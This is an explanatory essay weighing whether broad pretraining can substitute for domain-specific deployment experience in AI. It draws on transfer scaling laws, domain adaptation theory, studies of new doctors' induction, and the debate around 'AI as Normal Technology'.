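# Can broad pretraining replace domain-specific deployment experience in AI?

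## The claim that general training is enough, and the case against it

Developers can make an AI system competent at a line of work by training it beforehand on a very broad range of material, or by deploying it in a small role at first and improving it from what goes wrong. Most working systems use both methods, and the dispute is over the proportions. One view is that general training already gives the largest models enough knowledge to enter medicine, law or household robotics without years of learning on site. The other is that consequential work depends on things that no general training contains, which developers have to collect domain by domain. The answer matters a good deal for how quickly AI spreads into such work and for how much weight a hospital or law firm should give to a model's test scores.

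### How developers make a model, and how people use it

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. A language model begins as a large set of random numbers called weights. It receives text and predicts the next word or part of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. After trillions of words, the model can continue text on almost any subject, which takes considerable knowledge of those subjects. Developers call the result a foundation model when they plan to adapt it to many tasks.

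Developers then train the model further before release, in a stage called post-training. They use chosen examples, people's judgements of which answer is better, and tasks that software can score. Scored tasks became much more important in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described training on them as a major new stage in which the model attempts mathematics and coding puzzles, a program checks the answers, and the model develops strategies such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Companies now also build reinforcement-learning (RL) environments for office work. These are simulated workplaces with automatic scoring, where a model can practise using a web browser or a spreadsheet.

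A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, but the model can still use what a person gives it during a session, such as a contract or a dozen worked examples. This is called in-context learning. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described an early case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Given a list of house prices and floor areas, a model continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen. In-context learning does not change the weights, so a new session starts without what the model learned in the last one.

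Deployment experience is what developers, users or the model learn from real use, including which errors occurred, what people corrected and how cases turned out. Much of it can enter the model's weights only when the developer trains the next version. Continual learning, in which a model makes lasting improvements from what it encounters after release, would remove that wait.

### The argument from the feedback loop

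The best-known case for domain experience is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They present the essay as a worldview rather than a proof, but their argument about experience can be reduced to four premises.

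1. In consequential domains errors are costly and simulation is a poor stand-in for reality, so each round of real use can be only somewhat larger than the last.
2. Real use supplies the data for the next improvement, so a developer cannot jump ahead to the later rounds.
3. Much of what an organisation knows is tacit: people use it in their work but have not written it down. A model cannot pick it up by reading, and privacy concerns keep some of the written remainder away from AI companies.
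4. The loop of use and improvement therefore has to run separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation.

Their main illustration compares chess with driving. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with little more than the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Every game produced data for the next, losing did no harm, and within hours it played better than any human. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, those drives yielded better data, and the data improved the software. That took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round.

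To illustrate the growth limit with invented numbers, suppose a developer has a thousand miles of driving data, needs a billion, and can safely multiply the total by a factor *g* each year. The wait in years is log(needed miles ÷ starting miles) ÷ log *g*. This millionfold increase takes about twenty years if the total doubles every year, and six if it grows tenfold. AlphaZero had no such limit on growth, and each of its rounds lasted only moments.

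Narayanan and Kapoor accept that general methods save work. They describe computing as a ladder of generality on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do something new. Machine learning spared programmers from writing the logic for each task, and large language models made a translation application almost trivial to build. But they argue that this trend has not reached applications where mistakes have serious consequences. They accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise, but they don't extend it to products. A social network's recommender system, for example, runs on general machine learning and still needs something like a million lines of surrounding code. They also argue that tests made before release are not enough to show how well a system will work in practice. In their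 view, a high score on the bar exam is weak evidence of ability in legal practice, and a sepsis-prediction tool from the medical-records company Epic looked accurate in internal validation but did far worse in hospitals.

The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the fourth. Separate loops are necessary only if training on one task does little to improve performance on another. The essay gives reasons to expect such poor transfer but no measurement of it. Self-driving is a single case, and its two decades of development began long before foundation models existed, so a car developer in 2010 had no broadly trained model to start from.

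The essay also describes two kinds of slowness. A system may improve slowly because the necessary data come only from use, or it may already be good but spread slowly because firms, professions and laws take time to change. Narayanan put the claim about learning bluntly in his slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025): "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." Later statements emphasise institutions more. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor place many of the limits outside AI systems and conclude that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change constrains the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities does.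 That could be true even if pretraining supplied every skill a domain requires, so the claim that models must learn by doing needs separate evidence.

### One broad model in place of many narrow ones

The opposing argument begins with a change in how developers build systems. If they train a separate model from scratch for each of *n* tasks, at a cost *C* each, the total is *nC*. With a foundation model, they pay a large cost *F* once and a smaller cost *a* to adapt it to each task, for a total of *F + na*. When *a* is tiny, adding the hundredth domain costs almost nothing. Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about how large *a* is in a consequential domain, and whether developers can buy the adaptation quickly or need time in the field to achieve it.

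Amodei thinks it is small because of how earlier models developed. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow body of mostly literary text, and gains on that text carried over poorly to other kinds. Generalisation appeared with GPT-2, after the developers switched to a broad scrape of the internet. Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning is following the same path from narrow to broad training, starting with mathematics competitions, then moving to code and many other tasks. In his account, developers want enough variety in training for the model to handle tasks it has not practised. This does not require covering every skill, just as pretraining does not cover every possible sentence. Amodei thought that broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" to produce systems at the level of a data centre full of geniuses, and was more confident that they would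 go a large part of the way.

The GPT-2 episode is good evidence that breadth improves transfer between kinds of text. It is weaker evidence about a hospital ward, where the model would have to deal with consequences as well as words, and Amodei has a commercial interest in the larger conclusion. The interview is most useful where Patel presses on ordinary jobs, such as that of a video editor who spends months absorbing an employer's taste and audience. Amodei answered that a capable model would study the past edits, read the public's reactions and ask the staff questions. He then pointed to coding, where users seldom complain that the model has not worked at the company for a year. Patel objected that software is unusual because the code serves as a written memory of the project. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's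 code, whereas a model can read the code into its context and start. Amodei therefore grants that local knowledge matters, but disputes that a model must have worked in a place to acquire it. His answer is convincing where the knowledge is in files or somebody can put it into words, but the premise about tacit knowledge is that much of it is unrecorded and cannot be put into words.

Scott Alexander and colleagues challenge the driving example in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Teenagers can learn to drive by practising now and then for a few months, and some of them need only ten to twenty hours of driving to become passable. They argue that self-driving development has taken two decades because past systems learned inefficiently from data, not because there is a fixed limit on how fast driving can be learned. The comparison fits the case for pretraining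 fairly well, since teenagers start with years of general experience of moving objects and other people. But "passable" is a modest standard. Developers of driverless cars have to make serious errors rare and then show that they are rare, and twenty hours of driving is too little to show that for any driver.

Greater efficiency also saves less time than one might expect. In the invented example above, a system that needs a million miles of driving data instead of a billion still has to go through ten annual doublings, so a thousandfold reduction in data only halves the wait. The wait falls much further if general training also makes the early system safe enough to expand faster, but that is a separate claim and perhaps the more important one.

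The AI Futures Project's second reply disputes the idea that each sector needs its own loop. A hospital had to buy and install a sepsis predictor and train its staff to use it, whereas doctors simply opened ChatGPT. In one survey the reply cites, 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. A single general product can therefore gather experience in many sectors at once, through what Alexander and colleagues estimate is a few hundred million conversations a day. They ask how efficient a learner would have to be to learn something useful from that many conversations. This is a fair challenge to the fourth premise, but a conversation rarely includes the outcome, so the developer usually does not find out whether the doctor's patient recovered.

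Others would still collect domain data, but without deploying models in the field. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, proposes paying enough people to let a developer record them doing a task, then adding the recordings to the next training run. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, draws the opposite lesson from the same industry. If models were close to learning as people do, Patel argues, nobody would pay to train them in Excel beforehand. Patel also gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the same dinner answered that image classification is a textbook problem and a model could easily learn it. Patel argues that the task depends on how one laboratory prepares its slides, and that no one will build a training pipeline for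 each such task in each laboratory. Patel considers the objection that teaching a common tool once, centrally, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it on the job. That explains the Excel training, but it doesn't apply to tasks like identifying macrophages, which differ between laboratories.

Patel nonetheless rejects the view that institutions hold AI back, and quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who observes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once. Byrnes makes the underlying claim in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), which defines artificial general intelligence partly by the ability to operate unfamiliar remote-controlled robots "after very little practice". Byrnes says that today's language models are not such a system, and expects the ability to come from a different kind of learning algorithm. His argument is therefore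 not about foundation models, though readers sometimes take it that way.

### Three meanings of "skip"

These authors often answer different questions, because "skipping" domain experience can mean at least three things. Here, "field data" means data from the system's own use at work, so a recording of a human expert is domain data but not field data.

| What developers skip | A result in favour | A result against |
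|---|---|---|
| All domain data | A general model completes whole jobs to a professional standard in a domain for which its developers collected nothing | Performance rises steeply once developers add training material from the domain |
| Field data only | A system trained on archives, expert examples or simulation works at its first real sites without correction | The system passes tests on unseen cases, fails in use, and improves only with data from use |
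| Most field data | The cases, hours or miles needed to reach a fixed standard fall as pretrained models improve | That quantity stays level, or each new organisation costs as much as the first |

Amodei comes closest to arguing that models can skip domain data entirely, at least for any particular skill, if the local details are supplied in context. This version of the claim is also the hardest to test, because a scrape of the internet already contains case law and medical textbooks. A model that does well in law has therefore already trained on legal data. Robotics and the private routines of firms are better tests because the web contains so little data on either.

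Theahura's recipe skips only field data. Companies that buy expert demonstrations or build simulated offices do the same in practice, whatever their executives expect from generalisation. Alexander and colleagues need only the weakest version of the claim, in which developers skip most field data. Byrnes also needs only that version, though for a future kind of system. *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an essay on the blog Second Thoughts that reconstructs both sides, describes how the need for field data might shrink. A model that becomes superb at programming, where practice is easy to get, may acquire planning habits that let it advance in other areas with little feedback. A model that was strong in code but no quicker to learn anything else would be evidence against this.

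Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first two versions for consequential work. Their premises allow some version of the third, since a higher rung on their ladder could shorten the loop without removing it. They would still expect developers to spend a long time on site, and their guide cites OpenAI, which sends engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on recommendations for applying pesticide. This example is consistent with both sides unless we know how many hours each deployment takes. If the tenth deployment in farming takes as many hours as the first, the loop is running separately in each organisation, as they predict. If a better foundation model cuts the hours each time, pretraining is replacing part of the experience.

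## Four things that experience in a domain supplies

Hours on site are only a rough measure of what a developer gains from deployment, because the time goes into four different things:

- knowledge, meaning the facts and rules of the domain;
- skill, the ability to carry out a whole task under real conditions;
- local calibration, the fit between a worker or system and one site's cases, thresholds and procedures;
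- earned trust, the grounds that other people have for relying on the worker or system.

A foundation model may be deployed with a great deal of knowledge but without anyone's trust. Whether each benefit of experience can be obtained another way depends on whether people can write it down, whether it still works when they copy it elsewhere, who holds it, and how quickly it goes out of date.

### A new doctor in an unfamiliar hospital

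Newly qualified doctors make a useful comparison because they have years of general training and almost no experience of the job. Klitgaard, Stentoft and colleagues (2021), in *Struggling to fit the white coat and the role of contextual factors*, followed eleven of them at a Danish university hospital for 135 hours and interviewed 21. Judging by that study and several British ones, a doctor's start looks roughly like this:

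- The doctor brings knowledge of diseases and treatments, some practice in examining patients, and a few procedures that he or she may have seen only once.
- Over the following weeks the doctor learns how to order a blood test, whom to call at night, how long each task takes and how long a patient can safely wait.
- Before they withdraw supervision, senior doctors need to see the newcomer take accurate histories, make sound decisions in harder cases and ask for help in time.

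### Knowledge, including some that nobody has yet

Medical school teaches knowledge well. The British trainees in *First year doctors experience of work related wellbeing* felt that it had prepared them for the knowledge side of the job and little else. Such knowledge is easy to write down and copy, and a doctor and a model can learn it from the same textbook. It goes out of date as treatments change, but giving the model a new guideline during a session can correct for an old fact in its weights.

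Some knowledge doesn't exist until people use the product. *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* (Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley, 1978) separates what workers learn by building an aeroplane from what airlines learn by flying it. Wind tunnels and theory predicted performance imperfectly, and manufacturers set cautious limits on untried designs. Airlines learned how often an engine needed an overhaul only through long service, and could then keep it running beyond its expected life. The direct cost of operating a Boeing 707 fell from 1.56 cents per seat mile in 1959 to 1.0 cents in 1964. The paper attributes this to growing know-how, but airliners of that era also received better engines during their service lives, so learning may not explain all of it.

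Rosenberg later called the process "learning by using". Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, cite an example from his 1982 book *Inside the Black Box*, in which maintaining a jet engine after a decade of service may cost only 30% of what it did at first. No archive from before the engine existed could have contained the right overhaul interval, but once one airline had found it, that airline could write it down for others to use. Much of what the first hospitals to use a language model discover about it, such as which kinds of note it misreads, is probably also slow to find but easy to pass on.

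### Skill

Skill is harder to pass on. One of the Danish doctors could see that a patient with low potassium needed more of it, but still found it hard to decide to give it. Another had to perform a lumbar puncture on her first shift, when she had only watched one before and other patients kept arriving. Slightly more experienced colleagues worked much faster, partly because they examined only what seemed relevant.

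Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* gave economists their standard account of how work improves with practice. One of Arrow's examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per worker-hour rose by about 2% a year for fifteen years, or roughly a third in all, without new investment. Another came from the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright, who found that if the first airframe takes *b* hours of labour, the *N*th takes about *b* ÷ ∛*N*. The eighth airframe needs half as much labour as the first, and the sixty-fourth needs a quarter. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts the labour per airframe by about a fifth but requires twice as many additional aircraft as the previous doubling.

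As Geanakoplos explains in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Arrow thought that people learn by solving new problems, even though that formula seems to reward repetition. A more recent steel mill fits this view. In *Tweaking and the Horndal Effect*, Hendel and Spiegel found that the mill's output doubled in almost twelve years, although its product stayed the same and production conditions changed little. After allowing for investment and an incentive plan, they still had a large unexplained gain, which they attributed to continual small experiments. They inferred this from what was left over, and Rosenberg and colleagues had warned that such remainders can hide other causes. If Arrow was right, the number of conversations a chatbot has is a poor measure of its developer's experience, because a million routine exchanges may teach the developer less than a hundred cases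 that went wrong.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. Skilled people likewise cannot simply write out what they do. Polanyi's reason, given in a 1962 paper, was that we rely on the details while attending to the whole, and a detail loses its meaning if we attend only to it. Interviewing an expert for longer may therefore not uncover this knowledge.

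This is less of an obstacle for machine learning than it sounds. Polanyi's argument is about what people can state, and a model can also learn from examples. Face-recognition software learns from labelled photographs without anyone explaining how to recognise a face. But the model needs enough recorded examples with the right answers. To learn the new doctor's sense of how long a patient can wait, it would need records of busy shifts that include what the doctor put off and what happened to the patients, and these are much harder to collect than photographs.

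Each new doctor has to practise to gain skill, whereas every copy of a model has the skills in its weights from the day of release. People and firms also lose what they have learned. In *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, Benkard found that a manufacturer's experience lost value over time and that only some of it carried over to the next generation of aircraft. A model with fixed weights does not lose skills in this way, although the forms and software it works with change.

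### Local calibration

Klitgaard and colleagues found that doctors in the Danish hospital could use their medical training only once they had local know-how. On a first shift, one doctor was running to a cardiac arrest without knowing where the department was. Another had a list of three-digit pager numbers, suspected that the system needed five digits, and had to ask a nurse. One of the doctors said that this know-how mattered more than medical skill, since a colleague could always answer a medical question by phone. That view probably underrates medical training, because all of these doctors already had it and noticed what they lacked.

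People with experience elsewhere still need to learn local conditions. In *Motivations and challenges experienced among locums working in Norwegian rural general practice* (2026), experienced temporary doctors set time aside before each job to learn about the practice, the local geography and the emergency resources.

Most of this local knowledge could be written in a manual. In *Foundation doctors' induction experiences*, new doctors in Britain complained that they had not been given passwords, door codes or explanations of on-call work. The Danish hospital tried to explain its procedures, but it did so within a week or two, and the doctors could not remember them. A language model could read the same material in seconds and consult it on every case, which supports Amodei's view that a model can acquire local knowledge of a place without having worked there.

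It is hard to know what to put in the manual. Von Hippel and Tyre studied two new machines that a computer manufacturer had built to assemble circuit boards in its own factories. Users met 27 problems serious enough to repair, and 22 of them surprised both the users and the designers. In 15 of those 22, the relevant information existed while the designers were working, and in ten of the 15 the designers had it but did not see that it mattered. One machine used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. It worked in the laboratory on green sample boards but failed in the factory on light yellow ones. The factory staff knew that board colours varied but did not know that the designers would care, because colour mattered only with the camera the designers had chosen.

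Two machines in one company are a small sample, and a strong model might spot more of these conflicts than the engineers did. Still, the ten cases are evidence against the idea that supplying the documents is enough. Von Hippel and Tyre suggest a fuller simulation of the workplace as one remedy, but it would catch every problem only if it were complete.

The other seven surprises came from changes after installation. In one case, engineers thinned a plastic coating on the boards for an unrelated reason, and an inspection machine began to give unreliable measurements. Local calibration can last for years or fail the day a colleague changes something nearby. Most of it belongs to the institution and its staff (in the Danish hospital, often the nurses), and copying it elsewhere can do harm, since a hospital is worse off with another hospital's pager list than with none.

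### Earned trust

A doctor with all the necessary knowledge, skill and local habits would still begin under supervision, because the people who rely on a doctor decide whether to trust them. In Denmark, new doctors work under another doctor's legal responsibility until they receive their authorisation. Their supervisors decide case by case how much to entrust to them. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a student taking a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might be content to hear the student's summary afterwards, but would have to reconsider if the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain.

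A supervisor's decision to give a trainee a task depends only partly on the trainee's ability. *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) also lists the supervisor's general readiness to trust, the setting and the relationship between the two. A supervisor may trust a trainee and still do the task personally because the patient's illness makes an error too dangerous.

People can record the evidence for trust in certificates and references, but the trust itself is hard to transfer. One doctor in *What can be done to ease the transition*, a study of new paediatric registrars in Britain, expected seniors to give more support to a trainee they already knew and trusted than to a complete newcomer.

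### A language model in the same hospital

For a language model, the list changes:

- The model brings much more medical knowledge than the new doctor and whatever skills its developers trained. It can read the hospital's manual at once.
- Over the following weeks the product team and the staff connect it to the records system, set the thresholds for its alerts and discover which local facts nobody thought to supply. What they learn goes into the surrounding software, saved instructions and the habits of the staff, not into the weights.
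- Before they check it less often, clinicians need to see how it errs on their own patients, whether it signals doubt, and whether it performs as well after an update.

The comparison with a trainee fails when it comes to trust. Supervisors give a trainee more freedom partly because the trainee learns from correction and answers for the result. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, point out that an AI system does neither, and that an update may make it worse without warning, so people have to verify it again. A product team can save a correction and supply it in later sessions, but only if it notices the error. One good answer is also weak evidence that the next will be good, because, as *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (2026) notes, a model can give different answers to the same input, usually in confident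 language that hides its uncertainty.

The model also has a large advantage over a doctor, because a hospital can test it on thousands of past cases before any patient is at risk, and a second hospital using the same version can draw on the results. Such testing should shorten the period of close supervision, but past cases do not show how staff will respond to the model's advice, and a good score does not settle who is liable for an error.

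The table below lists possible substitutes for each kind of experience. "Purchased data" covers expert demonstrations, expert judgements and RL environments, and "archives" means records of past cases with their outcomes.

| Experience | Pretraining | Purchased data | Archives | Documents supplied in session | No substitute for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Most published facts and rules | Experts' unpublished rules and corrections | Patterns that no textbook describes | New guidelines and local rules | Facts that emerge only when people use the new system |
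| Skill | Parts of a task that people describe in text | Practice on whole tasks | Examples of tacit judgement, if the records include results | Worked examples and checklists | Conditions that nobody has recorded or simulated |
| Local calibration | A better starting point | Little, unless the data come from the site | Thresholds that fit the site's past cases | Procedures, contacts and stated preferences | Conflicts that nobody foresaw, and later changes at the site |
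| Earned trust | None | Independent experts' test results | Error rates on past cases | None | Observed performance at the site, and a person who answers for errors |

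## How pretraining carries over to a new domain

Training on novels, contracts and computer code can help a model with the notes of a hospital it has never encountered, though the reason is less obvious than when a model trained on medical textbooks answers medical questions. In several domains, researchers have measured how much of the domain's own data such general material can replace. In the best-known measurements, pretraining helps a great deal when a developer has little domain data and modest aims, but proportionately much less when the developer needs very good performance.

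### From prediction to reusable ability

A model improves during pretraining only by predicting better, so it learns internal representations of whatever helps prediction. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) works out what those are in three simple cases. If the sequence records tosses of one biased coin, the best guess about the next toss depends only on the numbers of heads and tails so far, so a good predictor has to keep those counts but not the order of the tosses. If a hidden process that changes state produces the sequence, the predictor has to keep a probability for each possible state, and if the sequence comes from one of several possible sources, it has to keep a probability for each source. Good prediction therefore requires estimating things that don't appear in the sequence.

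Ordinary text is far messier, but the same reasoning gives a plausible account of how general training becomes useful elsewhere:

1. Suppose a clinical note is about to name a drug. A model predicts the name better if its internal state reflects the likely diagnosis, even when the note doesn't give one.
2. A model has too few weights to learn every kind of document separately, so training favours representations that help with many kinds. Keeping track of negation, or of which event came first, helps with discharge notes, contracts and detective stories alike.
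3. The web is full of tasks that nobody labelled as tasks. A bilingual page is a translation exercise, a forum thread is practice in answering questions, and an abstract summarises the paper below it. A model that learns to predict such pages gets some practice at all of these.
4. In a new domain, the model has less left to learn. A few examples in the prompt may be enough to indicate which familiar task the user wants. A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on domain data, and much of that training can go into recombining representations that the model already has.

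Learning theory partly supports the last step. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, describes research in which a representation shared between tasks lets a model learn a new task from fewer examples. In one such framework, the upper bound on the error has two terms. The first shrinks as 1/√*p*, where *p* is the number of pretraining cases, and the second as 1/√*f*, where *f* is the number of domain cases. Unlimited pretraining removes the first term but does not change the second. Real models may do better than this bound, but the theory does not guarantee that broad pretraining alone is enough.

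### How much domain data pretraining is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the effect for one pair of domains, English text and the programming language Python. They trained some models on Python alone. They pretrained others on English and then fine-tuned them on Python. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to predict Python equally well without any pretraining. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it follows a simple formula:

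D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights in the model. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million weights and a developer who has collected 300,000 characters of Python. Then N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.7, so D_T is roughly 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or 142 million characters. Pretraining is worth about 475 times the data that the developer collected. (The paper's own chart of this case puts the ratio nearer 1,000, which gives an idea of how rough the fit is.) With more Python, the same formula gives:

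| Python collected (characters) | Python that pretraining is worth | Pretraining's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 99.8% |
| 3 million | 215 million | 99% |
| 30 million | 326 million | 92% |
| 465 million | 534 million | 53% |

Ten times as much Python raises pretraining's contribution by only about half, since 10^0.18 is about 1.5. To match what a model would learn from 143 million characters of Python, a developer has to collect 0.2% of them, but matching a billion characters requires collecting almost half. The billion-character figure is only an illustration, because Hernandez and colleagues found a good fit only when Python was scarce. Pretraining probably covers a smaller share of larger goals because English and Python have a limited amount in common, such as meaningful names, comments and the order of an explanation. Once the model is using all of that,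 most of what remains can be learned only from Python files. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to skip field data in driving or medicine, where the aim is to eliminate rare errors.

Other results in the paper are more encouraging and support the modest version of the claim about skipping experience, in which better pretrained models need less domain data to reach a fixed standard. Making the model ten times larger raised D_T about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python. Broadening pretraining so that other programming languages made up half of the data raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096. This makes pretraining worth about 546 million characters in the first case above, nearly four times as much as before.

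Most of this benefit was real transfer, not the result of stray Python in the English text. Before any fine-tuning, the pretrained models predicted Python about as well as if the English text had contained 0.3% Python. To test whether it did, Hernandez and colleagues added another 0.3%. If the text had already contained that much, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times. The text must therefore have contained much less than 0.3% Python.

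The formula is now mainly of historical interest. It describes small models, a single target domain and average prediction error, which is very different from success at a job. Later researchers have kept the general idea, but the constants vary widely and one has changed sign.

Barnett fine-tuned one model with 2.8 billion weights on five kinds of data and fitted a formula to the results. The formula includes a "transfer gap", the part of the error that would remain after unlimited pretraining and that only domain data can reduce. The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of a fictional world. For the encyclopedia, the fitted curve implies that after unlimited pretraining, halving the remaining reducible error would take about 280 times as much domain data. Stranger data doesn't always have a larger gap. The genome of a house cat had a smaller gap (0.55)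 than a statistics textbook (1.31), which Barnett attributes to the genome having little pattern for a model to learn.

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted Hernandez's formula to models that read electrocardiograms, the electrical traces of heartbeats. Pretraining reduced the domain data needed on all six tasks. The exponent on domain data ranged from 0.42, for detecting structural heart disease, to 2.59, on a task close to the pretraining. An exponent above 1 means that pretraining became worth more, relative to the domain data, as the domain data grew. This is the opposite of the Python result and cannot continue indefinitely. The exponent on model size was negative, so pretraining reduced the data needed proportionately more for smaller models. These models had learned only from heart traces, so the result is weak evidence about broad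 pretraining, but it is a reason not to assume that β = 0.38 holds in a new field. In particle physics, by contrast, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports that pretraining helped at every model size and helped larger models more.

More pretraining can also do harm. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest pretrained models performed worse than models trained from scratch once Python data was plentiful. They called this ossification, suggesting that the weights had become hard to adapt. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that in machine translation, additional pretraining data hurt when it was too unlike the task, and pretraining made little difference once the fine-tuning set was large enough. According to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), very long pretraining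 can make a model worse at adapting, and theory suggests that the damage is greatest when the new task is unlike the pretraining task.

A developer can estimate in advance which of these patterns will apply. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) used small training runs to estimate how much each kind of scan helps with the others. Often, one kind of scan helped another more than it was helped in return. A formula fitted to the small runs predicted an average error of 0.0227 for a larger run, and the actual figure was 0.0224. Measuring transfer this way takes few resources compared with collecting the data.

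### The error that only labelled cases reveal

All of these measurements require data from the new domain. A hospital would like to know how a model will perform before it has gathered any, and an older piece of theory explains how far that is possible. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier that learns in one domain, the source, and then has to work in another, the target. Leaving out a correction for small samples, they proved that

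target error ≤ source error + ½ · distance + λ

Source error is the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong in the domain where it trained. The distance measures how much the inputs of the two domains differ in ways that matter to the type of classifier used. A developer can approximate it without knowing any correct answers by training a second classifier to tell the two domains' cases apart. If the second classifier does no better than chance, the domains are close. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the two domains that any single classifier of that type could achieve.

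A spam filter shows why λ is a problem. Suppose two people receive the same mix of email, and 30% of it is newsletters, which one person considers spam and the other wants to read. A filter trained perfectly on the first person's mail has a source error of zero, and the distance is zero because the emails are the same. But the filter will misclassify 30% of the second person's mail. Any single filter will misclassify each newsletter for one of them, so λ is 0.3. The developer can't discover this from the second person's unsorted inbox and needs some emails that this person has marked. As Ben-David and colleagues observe, a developer with enough marked cases to estimate λ accurately would have little need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere.

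So a high score in one domain does not guarantee good performance in another, even when the data look similar. The labelled cases can be collected before the system goes into use, either from a hospital's archive, where the outcomes are already known, or from experts who label a sample. Knowledge of the subject can sometimes replace them. In their experiments on Amazon reviews, Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same whether the product is a book or a frying pan. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the error. For some pairs of products, the distance alone pushed that limit above one half, the error rate of a coin toss, and the researchers did not offer those values as estimates of the true error.

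The filter couldn't learn what the second person wanted, but someone could tell a language model to keep the newsletters. Pretraining has exposed the model to many people who state their preferences and then act on them, so it can use that instruction. This doesn't help with differences that nobody thinks to mention, such as the colour of the circuit boards.

The theorem assumes that the classifier does not change the target domain. The case for field testing is stronger when this assumption fails. For example, if doctors act on a sepsis alert, they change which patients deteriorate and which tests they order, and records from before the alert existed do not contain those cases.

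The same theory agrees with the later findings on diminishing returns. In a set-up modelled on the Amazon experiments, once the developer has about 3,130 labelled target cases, the theory's ceiling on error is lowest when the developer ignores all the source data, even if the supply is unlimited.

### Common tasks and rare ones

Even in a domain that looks familiar, a model can be good at one task and poor at a nearly identical one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression* from how pretraining works. They reasoned that a system that learns by predicting internet text should do better when the task is common in that text and when the answer is a likely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer.

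"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. Shifting by 13 places is a well-known internet convention and appears online more than a hundred times as often as shifting by 12, although neither is harder. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sample sentence with the 13-place shift. With the 12-place shift, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as a fluent sentence about an apocalypse. Across the cipher tests, it got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It correctly reversed a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. A hospital's unusual way of recording doses could cause similar errors because it is much rarer in the training data than the usual way, though no more difficult.

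Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, observed the effect developing during training. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has the greater area, but France appears about three times as often in the training text. Early in training, models tended to choose the country that appeared more often. Later they tended to choose the first or last country in the question, and after that they began to compare areas. Small models reached this last stage when relevant comparisons made up 0.1% of their training data, but not when they made up 0.01%. Evening out how often each country appeared weakened the early habit and sped up learning, so the frequencies helped cause these effects and were not merely correlated with them. The same sequence appeared in an open model with 32 billion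 weights, though not every stage appeared on every task. In the small models, the preference for common names faded but never quite disappeared.

This dependence is considerably weaker in reasoning models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters. The old pattern returned on harder tasks. When all the words began with the same letter, o1 was less accurate at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Even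 where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes generated far more text before answering the rare version.

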